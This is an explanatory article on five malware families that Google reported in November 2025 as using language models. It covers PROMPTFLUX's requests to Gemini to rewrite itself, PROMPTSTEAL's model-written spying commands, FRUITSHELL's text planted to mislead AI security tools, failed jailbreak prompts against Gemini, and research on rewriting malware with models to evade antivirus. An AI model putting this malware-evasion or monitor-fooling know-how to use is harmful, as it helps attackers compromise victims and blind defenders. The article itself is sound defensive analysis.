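# The five AI-using malware families Google reported in November 2025

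## What Google reported on 5 November 2025

On 5 November 2025, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks attackers and names the malicious software they use, described five malware families with some connection to artificial intelligence. A malware family is a set of malicious programs that share code and that analysts track under one name. In each case the AI is a large language model (LLM, or model for short), a system that produces text or program code in response to a written request, called a prompt. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists the five in a table, with a type and status label for each.

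| Family | Type of program | Where a model comes in | Google's status label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Reverse shell: connects the victim's machine to the attacker, who can then run commands on it | Carries text meant to get past security tools that use a model | Observed in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Dropper: puts other software on a machine | Requests rewritten versions of its own code from Gemini, Google's model | Experimental |
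| PROMPTLOCK | Ransomware: encrypts files so that the owner will pay to recover them | Runs scripts that a model writes during the attack | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Data miner: collects documents and system information | Runs commands that a model writes during the attack | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Credential stealer: takes the secret strings that open a developer's accounts | Uses AI tools already on the victim's machine to search for more secrets | Observed in operations |

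Google did not define the two labels. "Observed in operations" most naturally means that attackers have used the program against real targets. GTIG gave no victim count with the label, which applies to the whole program, so readers cannot infer from it that the AI part helped the attackers. FRUITSHELL, for example, is a publicly available reverse shell that would presumably work just as well without its AI-related text.

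"Experimental" covers two different situations. PROMPTFLUX's unknown author was still developing or testing it, and GTIG judged that in its current state it could not compromise a victim's device or network. Researchers at New York University wrote PROMPTLOCK as a proof of concept (code that shows a technique is possible), and the security firm ESET at first mistook it for an active threat, as NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* recounts.

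At least two of the five families were publicly known before Google's report. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) noted that the Ukrainian government had found PROMPTSTEAL in July. Ukraine's computer emergency team had reported it under the name LAMEHUG. In September, The Hacker News (2025) covered research by the security company SentinelOne that gave PROMPTSTEAL and PROMPTLOCK as examples of an emerging category, "LLM-embedded malware".

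### The press summary and the table

*AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (Geller, 2025), a brief for the trade site Cybersecurity Dive, reported that Google had found at least five malware families that "use AI to reinvent themselves and hide from defenders". Only PROMPTFLUX fits both parts of that description, at least in its author's intention, because it requests new code from Gemini to get past antivirus software.

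PROMPTSTEAL and PROMPTLOCK fit the description loosely at best. A model supplies their commands or scripts, which can differ between runs, but the program that requests them doesn't change. QUIETVAULT uses a prompt to look for secrets, and Google doesn't describe it as using AI to change or disguise itself. FRUITSHELL does try to hide, but by placing text where a defender's model will read it.

Google's later work supports the narrow reading. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) listed the malware the group had seen using models for obfuscation, which means rewriting code to make it harder to read or recognise without changing what it does. Of the five families reported in November, only PROMPTFLUX is on that list, under the heading "Dynamic Modification".

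Geller's generalisation began with the November report itself. Its key findings name PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL together and credit "these tools" with generating scripts, obfuscating their own code and creating malicious functions on demand, but further down GTIG describes AI-driven obfuscation only for PROMPTFLUX. Reporters then applied the claim to different numbers of families. Axios kept to two, SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025) added PROMPTLOCK, and Geller's article, which Utility Dive also ran the following week, extended the pooled abilities to all five. Google's own shorter texts were no more precise. Google (2025) announced malware that can "change its code on the fly" without specifying which, and Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience*, a later resource page, calls both PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL "polymorphic", a term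 that has a fairly exact meaning and is much older than language models.

### Signatures, behaviour and code that changes itself

Security software can recognise a malicious program in two broad ways. It can check the file, without running it, for static signatures, which are patterns known from earlier samples. It can also use behavioural detection, which means watching what the program does when it runs, such as which files it opens and alters, which processes it starts and which addresses it contacts. The *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, issued in 2013 by the US standards body NIST, describes antivirus software that relies on known characteristics as highly effective against known malware but not so effective against malware tailored to the target. Signature-based tools will fall behind if attackers can send every victim a unique version. NIST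 recommended using several detection techniques together.

Signatures are easy to escape because many different sequences of bytes do the same job. Ször and Ferrie give a small example in *Hunting For Metamorphic*, a 2001 white paper for the antivirus company Symantec. A processor can set a register (a small storage slot) to zero by subtracting the register from itself or by applying a certain logical operation to it. The two instructions have the same result but different bytes, so a virus that swaps one for the other breaks any signature that includes the original bytes.

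A program's actions on the machine are much harder to vary. Ransomware has to encrypt files, and data-stealing malware has to read documents and send them somewhere. But behavioural detection often has to let a program start before it can identify the program as malicious, and legitimate programs sometimes do odd things. Ször and Ferrie noted that behaviour blocking had never been as popular as ordinary scanners, and that some old viruses had beaten it.

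By then, virus writers had been exploiting the weakness of signatures for more than a decade. They began with encryption. The Cascade virus encrypted its body but kept the short routine that decrypted it fixed, so scanners used that routine as the signature. Polymorphic malware avoids this by giving each copy a new decryption routine and a freshly encrypted body. An early example is the 1260 virus, which Mark Washburn wrote in 1990. The body is still the same once decrypted, so scanners came to run suspect code in an emulator, a simulated computer, until it decrypted itself, and then look for the signature. Scanners took time to adjust, and when a ready-made polymorphic engine called MtE appeared, tests showed that most products missed some of the infected files, occasionally as many as 10 per cent.

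Metamorphic malware rewrites its code in each new copy while doing the same work, so it has no constant body to uncover. Win95/Regswap, from December 1998, did this crudely, changing only the registers its instructions used, and a signature with wildcards could still catch it. Win32/Ghost, from 2000, could arrange its ten subroutines in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, but search strings could still find it because the code inside each subroutine stayed the same. The Zperm family, from the same year, scattered jumps and meaningless filler through its instructions, and Ször and Ferrie concluded that no search string would detect it in a file or in memory.

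The closest precedent for PROMPTFLUX that Ször and Ferrie describe is Win32/Apparition, a virus that carried its own source code. It looked for a compiler on the infected machine, added and removed junk lines, and compiled a new version that looked completely different. Ször and Ferrie did not find the technique surprising, because source code is much simpler to vary than machine code, and many script viruses already inserted and removed junk in the same way. PROMPTFLUX is also a script, written in Microsoft's VBScript language, but it is new in using a model on somebody else's servers to do the rewriting. The model can in principle make changes that no fixed routine contains, and the owner of the servers can cut off the program's access.

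Even specialists use "polymorphic" and "metamorphic" loosely. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, treats them as synonyms. In either usage, the program has to change its own code. GTIG wrote that PROMPTFLUX's developer was aiming for a "metamorphic script", which agrees with the Symantec definition. GTIG describes PROMPTSTEAL as varying the commands it runs but not its own code, so Google Cloud's term "polymorphic" does not fit it.

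### Three relations between malware and AI

Geller first says that attackers have begun using AI to develop malware, then turns to new strains that change in real time during an attack. A program can be developed with AI without changing during an attack, and vice versa.

Malware written by an AI model does not have to contain any AI itself. The FunkSec ransomware is a likely example. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted seven versions with build dates between 1 and 6 January 2025 and took the pace as a sign of AI help. CANFAIL, which Google Threat Intelligence Group found in Russia-linked attacks on Ukrainian organisations, contains blocks of unused code that a model probably wrote as camouflage. The source code includes comments saying that these blocks serve no purpose. Google did not use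 AI authorship as a reason for including any of the five November families in its table.

PROMPTFLUX, PROMPTSTEAL, PROMPTLOCK and QUIETVAULT are on Google's list because they consult a model while they run, regardless of whether AI also helped write them. According to Cybersecurity News, SentinelOne's researchers had made the same distinction in September, separating malware with a model's capabilities built in from malware that a model merely created, which they considered still immature. Malware that consults a model must be able to reach one, through an online service or on the victim's own machine. If it can't, it loses whatever the model was supposed to contribute.

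FRUITSHELL fits neither group. Its prompts are meant for AI security tools that may examine it, so the only model involved is the defender's. If the defender does not use one, the prompts have no effect.

Mixing these up leads to wrong conclusions. Unit 42 collected its samples using criteria broad enough to include cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the file name, and concluded that AI changes how malicious code is written, not how it runs. That is reasonable for FunkSec, but it cannot be true of PROMPTSTEAL, which gets its commands from a model while it runs.

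### What had changed since January

Ten months earlier, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) had given a calmer account of how government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries used Gemini. They used it to research targets, fix code, translate and draft text, and Google compared the Chinese groups to an IT administrator trying to save time. The hackers became more productive but, as far as Google could see, gained no novel capabilities. Google called AI "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". A few hackers pasted in publicly available prompts meant to defeat Gemini's safeguards, but these failed.

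The January report also distinguished attackers who use a model to speed up their own work from attackers who instruct a model to take a malicious action, such as finding sensitive data and sending it out. The overwhelming majority of the activity was attackers speeding up their own work.

In November GTIG reported that attackers were now "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations", which it called a "new operational phase of AI abuse". The strongest evidence for this is PROMPTSTEAL. In June 2025 GTIG had identified APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian government, using PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. This was the first time GTIG had seen malware query a model in a live operation.

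The two reports are not fully comparable. The January evidence came from prompts people had entered in the Gemini web application. Those prompts would not have revealed PROMPTSTEAL, which queries another company's model through Hugging Face, a platform for openly available models. But GTIG says it identified both PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL in June 2025, so the change since January is probably not just a result of GTIG looking in more places.

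It is less clear how big a change this was, and Google's wording varied on the day. Sandra Joyce, the vice-president in charge of Google's threat intelligence, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware (Joyce, 2025), which was softer wording than the report's. GTIG called the new tools "nascent". It also said that several of the other cases in its report, in which North Korean, Iranian and Chinese groups used Gemini as an assistant, were similar to what it had found in January. Billy Leonard, a technical lead in the group, told Axios that this was not a case of "the sky is falling".

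Google has a commercial interest in how readers interpret these findings. It sells threat intelligence, and the November report opens with an invitation to book a demonstration. It also runs Gemini, the model that PROMPTFLUX called, which gives it a reason to present the misuse as under control. GTIG reported that Google had disabled the assets behind PROMPTFLUX and trained Gemini to refuse such requests. Leonard told Axios that his main worry was open models, which attackers can download and whose guardrails they may be able to weaken. The point is technically fair, but it also favours Google's product over its free competitors. Running Gemini does, however, give Google evidence of the model's misuse that outsiders lack. Readers can check Google's account of at least PROMPTSTEAL and PROMPTLOCK against those of the Ukrainian government and the university, respectively.

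## PROMPTFLUX, a dropper meant to have Gemini rewrite it

A dropper usually carries the software it installs in encoded form, to hide it from file scanners, then decodes and runs it when someone opens the dropper. PROMPTFLUX is a dropper written in VBScript, a plain-text format that Windows can run directly. Because the script doesn't need to be compiled, anything that can write text can in principle write a new version of it.

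According to Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), PROMPTFLUX first decodes and runs a decoy installer that it carries, so a victim who thinks they have downloaded an ordinary program sees an ordinary installation. GTIG mentions no other software inside the dropper, which suggests that the samples it examined had nothing harmful to drop.

PROMPTFLUX then sends a request to Gemini, which requires an API key, a secret string that identifies the account making the request. The key is written into PROMPTFLUX's code. The request specifies the model Gemini 1.5 Flash, with a suffix that, according to GTIG, always selects the current stable release. The suffix keeps the program from failing when Google retires an old release, but it also leaves Google in control of which model does the rewriting and how readily that model refuses.

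Gemini is supposed to reply with a script, which PROMPTFLUX would save as the new version of itself in the Startup folder. Windows runs the contents of that folder each time the user logs in, so the malware would survive a restart. PROMPTFLUX also tries to copy itself to removable drives and to mapped network shares, which are folders on other machines that appear as local drives on this one. Axios reported that PROMPTFLUX uses Gemini to move to other systems, but GTIG describes this step as plain file copying, which needs no model.

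### The two versions

GTIG found several variations of PROMPTFLUX and described two, which differ in what they request from Gemini and what they do with the response.

The first version has a module named "Thinking Robot". At intervals it asks Gemini for VBScript code that would help it evade antivirus software, tells the model to return only code, and saves the answers in a log file. The program also contains a function for updating itself, but the author had commented it out, marking its lines as notes so that the computer skips them. This version therefore saves the new code but never changes itself. GTIG took the unused function and the log as clear evidence that the author wanted a script that could evolve over time. The log would let someone read Gemini's answers before allowing the program to act on them.

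In the second version, a function called "Thinging" replaces "Thinking Robot". (The Register's *Attackers abuse Gemini AI to develop ‘Thinking Robot’ malware* (2025) printed the name as "Thinking".) The program now prompts Gemini every hour to rewrite the program's entire source code. The prompt tells Gemini to act as an expert in disguising VBScript and to keep the decoy installer, the API key and the rewriting logic. Each new copy uses the key and the logic to send itself to Gemini for the next rewrite, which GTIG calls a "recursive cycle of mutation".

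PROMPTFLUX's self-modification is often said to have been switched off, but this is certain only for the Thinking Robot version, because GTIG does not say that the hourly function was disabled. GTIG documents code written to make the malware replace itself with a working new copy, but reports no instance of either version doing so.

### How Google found it and what it could do

Google's analysts found PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025 on VirusTotal, a service that runs uploaded files through dozens of antivirus engines and shows which engines flag them. Axios reported that the analysts were searching uploads for code that called Gemini, and that they saw the author upload updated versions, probably to test how well each one escaped detection. Files uploaded to VirusTotal are also shared with the developers of the antivirus engines.

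The call to Gemini, which was supposed to help hide PROMPTFLUX from scanners, made the program easy for Google to find. Plenty of legitimate software contacts AI services. Steve Miller, who leads GTIG's technical work on AI threats, told The Register that the behaviour was not overtly malicious but that it was "exceedingly rare for a Visual Basic Script macro to behave this way".

GTIG did not attribute PROMPTFLUX to any known group. It thought the filenames were typical of financially motivated criminals, because they used varied lures that might appeal to a wide range of users in any country or industry. The one example it printed, "crypted_ScreenRec_webinstall", looks like the name of an installer for a screen recorder. "Crypted" is criminals' slang for a file already disguised from antivirus software. It is an odd word to show a victim, so this may have been a test file. Filenames are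 also weak evidence of who wrote the malware. PROMPTLOCK, which was also found on VirusTotal, turned out to be the work of university researchers. No public evidence rules out a hobbyist or a researcher behind PROMPTFLUX, although researchers don't normally disguise their samples as downloads for the general public.

GTIG concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing because its author had commented out some unfinished features and limited how often the program could call Gemini. GTIG also judged that the malware could not yet compromise a victim's device or network, which is a little puzzling because the program installs itself in the Startup folder and copies itself to shared drives. GTIG probably meant that PROMPTFLUX had no way to break in by itself and nothing harmful to do once a user had opened it.

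GTIG did not specify which assets Google had disabled. The Register understood them to be accounts, while David Sancho, a senior threat researcher at the security company Trend Micro, said that Google had disabled the API keys. Sancho told O’Flaherty (2025), in *AI Autopsy*, that new infections were therefore "already ineffective". He must be right about the rewriting. The hourly version is especially vulnerable because its prompt instructs Gemini to keep the same key in every new copy, so Google could stop all the copies from changing further by cancelling that one key, however different they had become. The decoy, the Startup entry and the copying to other drives do not depend on Gemini and would presumably still have worked.

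### Would the chain of copies hold?

If Google had not intervened, the model would have had to produce a program every hour that runs and can carry out the next rewrite. Let *p* be the probability that a rewrite does both. If the rewrites are independent, the probability that *n* in a row succeed is *p*ⁿ. The values of *p* below are invented for illustration, since nobody has published a measured one for PROMPTFLUX.

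| Chance that one rewrite succeeds (*p*) | Chain survives a day (24 rewrites) | Chain survives a week (168 rewrites) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.0002 |

With a success rate of 95 per cent, the chain has less than a one-in-three chance of lasting a day, even though that rate would be respectable for most programming tasks. For an even chance of lasting a week, *p* would have to be about 0.996.

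A rewrite can fail in two ways. The new copy may not run, or it may run with the part that calls Gemini missing or damaged. In the second case the malware keeps running but stops changing, so an ordinary signature will detect it from then on. If each failure has a probability of only 1 per cent, *p* is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, and the chance of the chain lasting a day falls to 0.62.

Several of the calculation's assumptions are open to question. It treats every failure as final, and GTIG describes no check or fallback that would let the malware recover. It counts rewrites, so a computer that is on for eight hours a day would go through only eight of them daily. It also follows a single chain, whereas an attacker with 1,000 infected machines and a *p* of 0.95 would expect about 292 chains to be intact after a day. That may be enough for a criminal who does not care which victims he keeps.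 But 1,000 machines would send up to 24,000 requests a day on the same key, and Google would have a good chance of noticing.

Assuming that the rewrites are independent is probably too generous to the attacker. Each rewrite starts from code that the model has already made harder to read, and disguised code tends to be longer. The model also has to reproduce the script's encoded installer exactly, and the installer is presumably a long string of meaningless characters. I expect errors to become more frequent over successive generations.

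This problem was less severe for older self-rewriting viruses because their authors could debug a fixed rewriting routine before release, while PROMPTFLUX's author could not know what Gemini would send back.

### Hutchins's objection

The security researcher Marcus Hutchins made the best-known case against taking PROMPTFLUX seriously, in a LinkedIn post quoted by The Hacker News (2025). His main point was that the prompt was "working under the assumption that Gemini just instinctively knows how to evade antiviruses", which he said it does not. He added that nothing ensured that a new copy would work or differ from earlier ones, and that the malware's author had commented the function out anyway. Tony Gee, a consultant at 3B Data Security, relayed the argument to O'Flaherty more bluntly, saying that PROMPTFLUX doesn't work because Gemini doesn't know how to evade antivirus software. O'Flaherty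 noted that part of Hutchins's post was no longer visible by then.

GTIG's description of the prompt as "highly specific" doesn't quite contradict Hutchins. By GTIG's account, the prompt specifies the programming language, the purpose and the format of the answer. GTIG does not describe it as specifying which antivirus product to evade, which part of the program a scanner had recognised, or whether the last copy had escaped detection. Gemini would be guessing at these, whereas a human malware author who uploads a file to VirusTotal, changes it and uploads it again has that information.

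Hutchins is also right that nothing ensures that the rewritten copy works. The hourly prompt tells the model to keep the decoy, the key and the rewriting logic, which GTIG says ensures that the new variant remains viable. But GTIG describes no test of whether the model has kept them.

His point about variation is weaker. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same request tends to produce different code each time. Sancho assumed that "each generation of the malware is different from the last". Researchers have measured whether such differences are large enough to affect a scanner's results, though not on PROMPTFLUX itself.

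### Experiments with model-rewritten malware

Researchers were using models to rewrite malware before PROMPTFLUX. The survey *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI model, to rewrite the source code of existing malware. They tested six antivirus products on 160 variants, and some products missed some of them. The survey rated the technique as partially effective. In another study it covers, researchers used the older GPT-3 to produce 4,820 working variants, some of which escaped most antivirus engines. The number of working variants is not enough to calculate *p*, which also depends on how many attempts failed.

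*LLMalMorph* (2025), a study funded by Cisco Research, comes closer. The researchers took ten pieces of Windows malware with public source code and had Codestral-22B, an open model run on a single graphics card, rewrite them one function at a time under six kinds of instruction. This produced 618 variants. They submitted each one to VirusTotal three times and recorded the average share of engines that flagged it. To judge whether a variant still worked, they compared its sequence of requests to Windows with the original's and required at least 96 per cent of the original sequence to appear in the same order.

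The table gives the VirusTotal results for seven of the ten samples. The last column covers only variants that were flagged by fewer engines than the original was.

| Original malware | Engines flagging the original | Engines flagging the variants, on average | Less-detected variants that kept their function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exeinfector (virus) | 72.0% | 40.7% | 75.0% |
| RansomWar (ransomware) | 65.7% | 50.3% | 55.6% |
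| HiddenVNC (remote control) | 76.5% | 64.7% | 75.0% |
| Dexter (attacks payment terminals) | 83.0% | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Fungus (general crimeware) | 73.6% | 63.2% | 31.5% |
| Conti (ransomware, encrypting part) | 65.3% | 63.7% | 19.6% |
| Babuk (ransomware, encrypting part) | 71.8% | 70.3% | 30.0% |

Rewriting often helped the malware avoid detection, but most of the variants were still easy to catch. Of the 618 variants, 449 had a lower detection rate than their original, but in six of the seven rows at least half of the engines still flagged the average variant. The exception was Exeinfector, a program of only 230 lines. PROMPTFLUX is a single script, so it is probably more like Exeinfector than like Conti, whose encrypting part has 8,031 lines in 35 files.

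The figures in the last column are stronger evidence against unattended rewriting. According to the study's summary, at least 66 per cent of the less-detected variants kept their function in four samples, but those were the four best. In the other six, the VirusTotal figure ranged from about 20 to 56 per cent. RedPetya, another ransomware program, had the highest figure, 86 per cent. If that were the value of *p* for an hourly rewrite, the chain would have a 2.5 per cent chance of lasting a day.

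That comparison is rough. Many of the variants combined changes to several functions, and a script is easier to rewrite than a large compiled program. Codestral-22B is also far weaker than the best models of 2026. But when a rewritten program failed to compile, one of the researchers repaired it by hand, sometimes filling in code that the model had left as a placeholder. The repairs took 13.67 hours in all, a little over a minute per variant. An attacker could easily do that work at a desk, but PROMPTFLUX would have nobody to do it on a victim's machine.

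*LLMalMorph* also offers some support for Hutchins's main point, because it shows that a model can make code look more complicated without making it look less like malware. One of the six instructions asked for obfuscation, roughly as PROMPTFLUX does, and it was not among the more effective ones. On a second scanning service, Hybrid Analysis, it raised the detection rate of Exeinfector from about 27 to 41 per cent at one stage, perhaps because the model had added a trick that scanners already recognised. Against a machine-learning detector, the obfuscated variants had a success rate of zero for three of the four samples tested and 33 per cent for the fourth.

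In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of Hutchins's point about variation, and name PROMPTFLUX among the cases that prompted concern. They had Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, repeatedly write a data-stealing program in four parts. In one condition they specified only what the code had to do. In the other they also told the model to vary the code and showed it a record of its previous versions. They measured how much the programs differed in structure, on a scale where 0 means identical.

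The programs differed even when nobody asked for variety, with average distances of 0.24 to 0.38 for the functional parts. So a model doesn't need a special source of randomness to produce different code, and Hutchins's worry about this looks misplaced, at least for a model of that strength. The differences grew when the researchers asked for variety. For three of the four parts, software that groups similar files then left at least 88 per cent of the versions ungrouped.

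Yet one static signature caught every version in both conditions. The model had varied the code within each part but not the connections between the parts, which the signature looked for. Hortea and colleagues call this kind of variation wide but shallow, and they warn that a program written in one piece might be harder to detect this way. Different things stay constant in PROMPTFLUX's hourly version, because its prompt tells the model to preserve the decoy and the key. These would give a defender with one copy good candidates for a signature that also matched its descendants, unless a rewrite happened to disguise them.

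Every program that Hortea and colleagues counted worked, because they had built testing into the process. A second copy of the model wrote tests for the first three parts, an ordinary script checked the assembled program, and any errors went back to the model for another attempt. A finished program cost between $0.41 and $0.73, so with a strong model and automatic testing, cost is no longer much of an obstacle to making working variants. The researchers tested the programs on their own machines before any hypothetical attack, whereas PROMPTFLUX was meant to rewrite itself on the victim's machine without testing the result.

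An attacker might try to avoid depending on Gemini by shipping a small model with the malware. Hortea and colleagues tried seven such models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), on only one of the four parts. Only the largest produced working code at a rate worth reporting, succeeding in 5.1 per cent of 2,480 attempts. The study did not test whether variants escape behavioural detection. Rewriting would not have helped PROMPTFLUX much against such detection, since every working copy still has to contact Gemini and write itself to the Startup folder.

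### An early indicator of what?

GTIG argued that PROMPTFLUX mattered as a sign of future attacks, whether or not it worked yet. The November report called this type of obfuscation "an early and significant indicator" of how attackers would probably use AI in future. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told O'Flaherty that most of the new malware was experimental but was "a step forward from hypothetical", and that it would soon be practical. Hutchins's objections are to the program as its author had written it in 2025, so they don't refute GTIG's forecast. Martin Kraemer of the security company KnowBe4 said the report showed that attackers wanted malware that regenerates every hour but had not yet perfected it.

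Six months later, the forecast had only partly come true. PROMPTFLUX was still the only one of the four families on Google Threat Intelligence Group's (GTIG's) May 2026 list to appear under "Dynamic Modification". The text beside the list credits HONESTCUE, a later family, with just-in-time self-modification in nearly the same words GTIG had used for PROMPTFLUX in November, which looks like a mix-up. GTIG still described such uses as often experimental. Hultquist said much the same about AI-using malware that month in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), and said his group was watching for attackers to "find something that works at scale".

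Two of the other families on the list, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, had reached real targets in Ukraine, camouflaged with code that a model had written in advance. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places, only to look like an ordinary administrative script. Code of this kind needs no API key or connection to a model once it is on the victim's machine, and the attackers can make sure it runs before they send it.

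## PROMPTSTEAL, a spying tool that gets its commands from a model

PROMPTSTEAL can't steal anything without a connection to a model, but its operators sent it to real targets. On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's national computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, learned that officials in executive bodies were receiving emails with a malicious attachment. The sender posed as a representative of the relevant ministry and used a compromised email account. According to CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025), the attachment was a ZIP archive named to look like a PDF. It contained PROMPTSTEAL, a Python program that CERT-UA calls LAMEHUG.

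CERT-UA's notice describes the targets as the security and defence sector in its title and as executive authorities in its text. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a summary from the state communications service to which CERT-UA belongs, uses both descriptions. The emails probably went to government bodies concerned with defence, but neither document names one. Splunk, a company that sells security monitoring software, decoded the PDF that the program shows its victims and found that it was aimed at a government agency or department.

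### The attribution to APT28

CERT-UA linked the attack to APT28 with moderate confidence, which in intelligence reporting usually means the evidence is credible but leaves room for another explanation. APT28 is part of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and is best known for hacking the US Democratic National Committee in 2016. *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, pointed out that CERT-UA gave no reasons for the attribution.

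Google Threat Intelligence Group names APT28 without any such qualification. It also dates its own discovery to June, at least ten days before CERT-UA heard about the emails, so it may have had separate evidence, but it published none. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), a catalogue entry from April, attributes the malware to APT28 just as firmly, but it compiles earlier reports and adds no new evidence. Google and CERT-UA are both well placed to know and they agree, but outsiders can do little to check either attribution.

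### Two disguises

During its investigation, CERT-UA found at least two more versions of the program, disguised as an AI image generator. Later accounts have confused these with the version in the emails. Splunk wrote that, according to CERT-UA, the malware arrived as an email attachment disguised as an image generator, and MITRE's entry repeats this. But CERT-UA did not say how people received the image-generator versions.

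The differences are clearest in Splunk's analysis and in Simonovich's (2025), which the network security company Cato Networks published in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*.

| | Emailed version | Image-generator versions |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim sees | A PDF document | A program that makes images |
| How it reached people | Emails from a compromised account | Unknown |
| Requests to the model, as stored in the file | Encoded, so not readable at a glance | Apparently in plain text |
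| How the stolen data leaves | Web upload | File transfer through a login on the attackers' server |

The image generator works. It sends the user's description to an image model through Hugging Face, the same platform the malware uses to get its commands. A working generator is a better disguise than a program that opens and does nothing, and it gives the program an innocent reason to contact Hugging Face. The example description Simonovich found in the code asks for a picture of a naked woman, and one of the file names includes the word "uncensored". This is an odd lure for a ministry official at work, so the attackers may have meant these versions for other people, or may still have been trying out disguises.

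### One run, step by step

While the victim reads the PDF or waits for a picture, PROMPTSTEAL sends two requests in the background to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model that the Chinese company Alibaba built for programming. The first is for Windows commands that collect details of the computer, including its hardware, running programs, network connections and the organisation's directory of users and machines. The second is for commands that search the folders where people usually keep documents and copy office files, PDFs and text files into a single folder. Both requests require the model to return only commands, all on one line, because the program would try to run any explanation as a command.

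The requests go to Hugging Face, which passes them to a company that hosts the model, and the model returns a line of Windows commands. The addresses in Simonovich's analysis point to Hyperbolic as the host for the commands and Nebius for the pictures.

PROMPTSTEAL runs the line at once, without checking whether it contains commands or whether they are correct and safe. GTIG describes the commands as "blindly executed". The program then sends the system details and copied documents to a server the attackers control. CERT-UA found that the server infrastructure and the email account belonged to legitimate owners whose systems the attackers had compromised.

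Splunk intercepted the model's replies and could see what commands the malware would run. The commands used standard Microsoft tools that administrators use to inventory machines and copy files. Splunk also states that the commands run with administrator-level privileges, but it doesn't describe how the malware would get them. Most of the work wouldn't need those privileges, since users can normally list their computer's hardware and copy their own documents.

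PROMPTSTEAL sends the same two requests from every machine, with no information about the machine's owner or contents, so neither the program nor the model tailors the attack to the victim. The model isn't given the documents, isn't used to select among them, and gets no report of whether its commands worked.

### Model-supplied and built-in commands

Since the requests never change and the tasks are routine, the developers could have put the commands straight into the program. Süleyman Özarslan, a co-founder of the security company Picus, thought any competent developer would have done so. *APT28’s Toolkit* (Underhill, 2025) quotes him as calling PROMPTSTEAL "arguably the most inefficient malware design I've seen in years" and its use of a model "hardcoding with extra steps". Özarslan suggested that the developers wanted to look cool or were too lazy to learn how one of the commands works.

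Saving effort doesn't fully explain why PROMPTSTEAL gets its commands from a model on every victim's machine. A developer who doesn't know the commands can ask a model once, test the answer and paste it into the program, which is less work than building in a connection to Hugging Face. Querying the model again on each machine makes sense only if the attacker gains something from doing it there.

One possible advantage is that the file doesn't contain the commands, so a scanner that looks for a suspicious series of inventory commands won't find it before the program runs. But the file has to contain the requests to the model and whatever key the program uses. *LABScon25 Replay*, a talk by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro on their work at SentinelOne, explains that defenders can search for these. An encoded request is harder to spot, but a malware author could encode a built-in command in the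 same way.

Long before language models existed, attackers could also keep commands out of a file by sending them from a server. APT28 does this with BEARDSHELL, a program that runs commands on infected machines and communicates with its operators through Icedrive, an ordinary cloud storage service. The Hacker News' *APT28 Uses BEARDSHELL and COVENANT Malware to Spy on Ukrainian Military* (2026) covers ESET's research on the program. An operator can look at what one command returned before choosing the next, and can pick commands to suit a particular victim. PROMPTSTEAL gives up that flexibility, and the attackers still need a server to receive the documents.

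The other possible gain is that the commands vary between runs, so a defender who has seen one infection may not recognise the exact commands in the next. The published evidence suggests the variation is small. Simonovich reprints a line of commands that CERT-UA recorded, and the replies Splunk intercepted rely on the same main tools. Splunk's 14 detection rules for LAMEHUG include separate rules for queries about the processor, disks, memory and network adapters, all of which appear in CERT-UA's example. Such rules are useful only if the malware keeps making the same queries.

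This makes some of the stronger claims about PROMPTSTEAL hard to accept. Simonovich wrote that signature-based detection fails because the model generates the commands dynamically. But the program itself stays the same, and Simonovich's article lists digital fingerprints for four of its files, which security software can use to recognise exact copies. Splunk introduces PROMPTSTEAL as malware that adapts its behaviour to evade detection, but getting different commands from the same prompt isn't adaptation. To adapt, the program would have to send the model information about the machine it was on or the results of its previous commands, and nobody who analysed it has described it doing so.

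These gains are modest, and relying on a model gives the attacker several more ways to fail. If the victim's network blocks Hugging Face, or the service is down, PROMPTSTEAL has no commands to run. A program with built-in commands would still collect the documents and could wait for a connection to send them. The companies between the malware and the model can also stop it by refusing the requests or cancelling the keys, but they would first have to recognise that these belong to malware. That isn't easy from the wording alone, because neither request mentions theft and a system administrator could plausibly send either. For the same reason, a model's usual refusals would probably not help much.

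The attackers seem to have prepared for the loss of some keys. Simonovich counted about 270 Hugging Face API keys, called tokens, which GTIG thought were probably stolen. If the program can try another token when one fails, it would still have about 27 left after nine in ten had stopped working. This protects it against owners who notice the theft and change their tokens, but much less against Hugging Face, which could extract all the tokens from a single copy of the malware and cancel them together.

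*How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, by the security company Intezer, leaves open whether the malware carries a token or registers for one while it runs, and notes that Hugging Face's free tier doesn't require a credit card. But Intezer relied on Splunk's analysis, which did not report any embedded credentials for the model. Simonovich's count is more specific and fits GTIG's judgement that the tokens were stolen.

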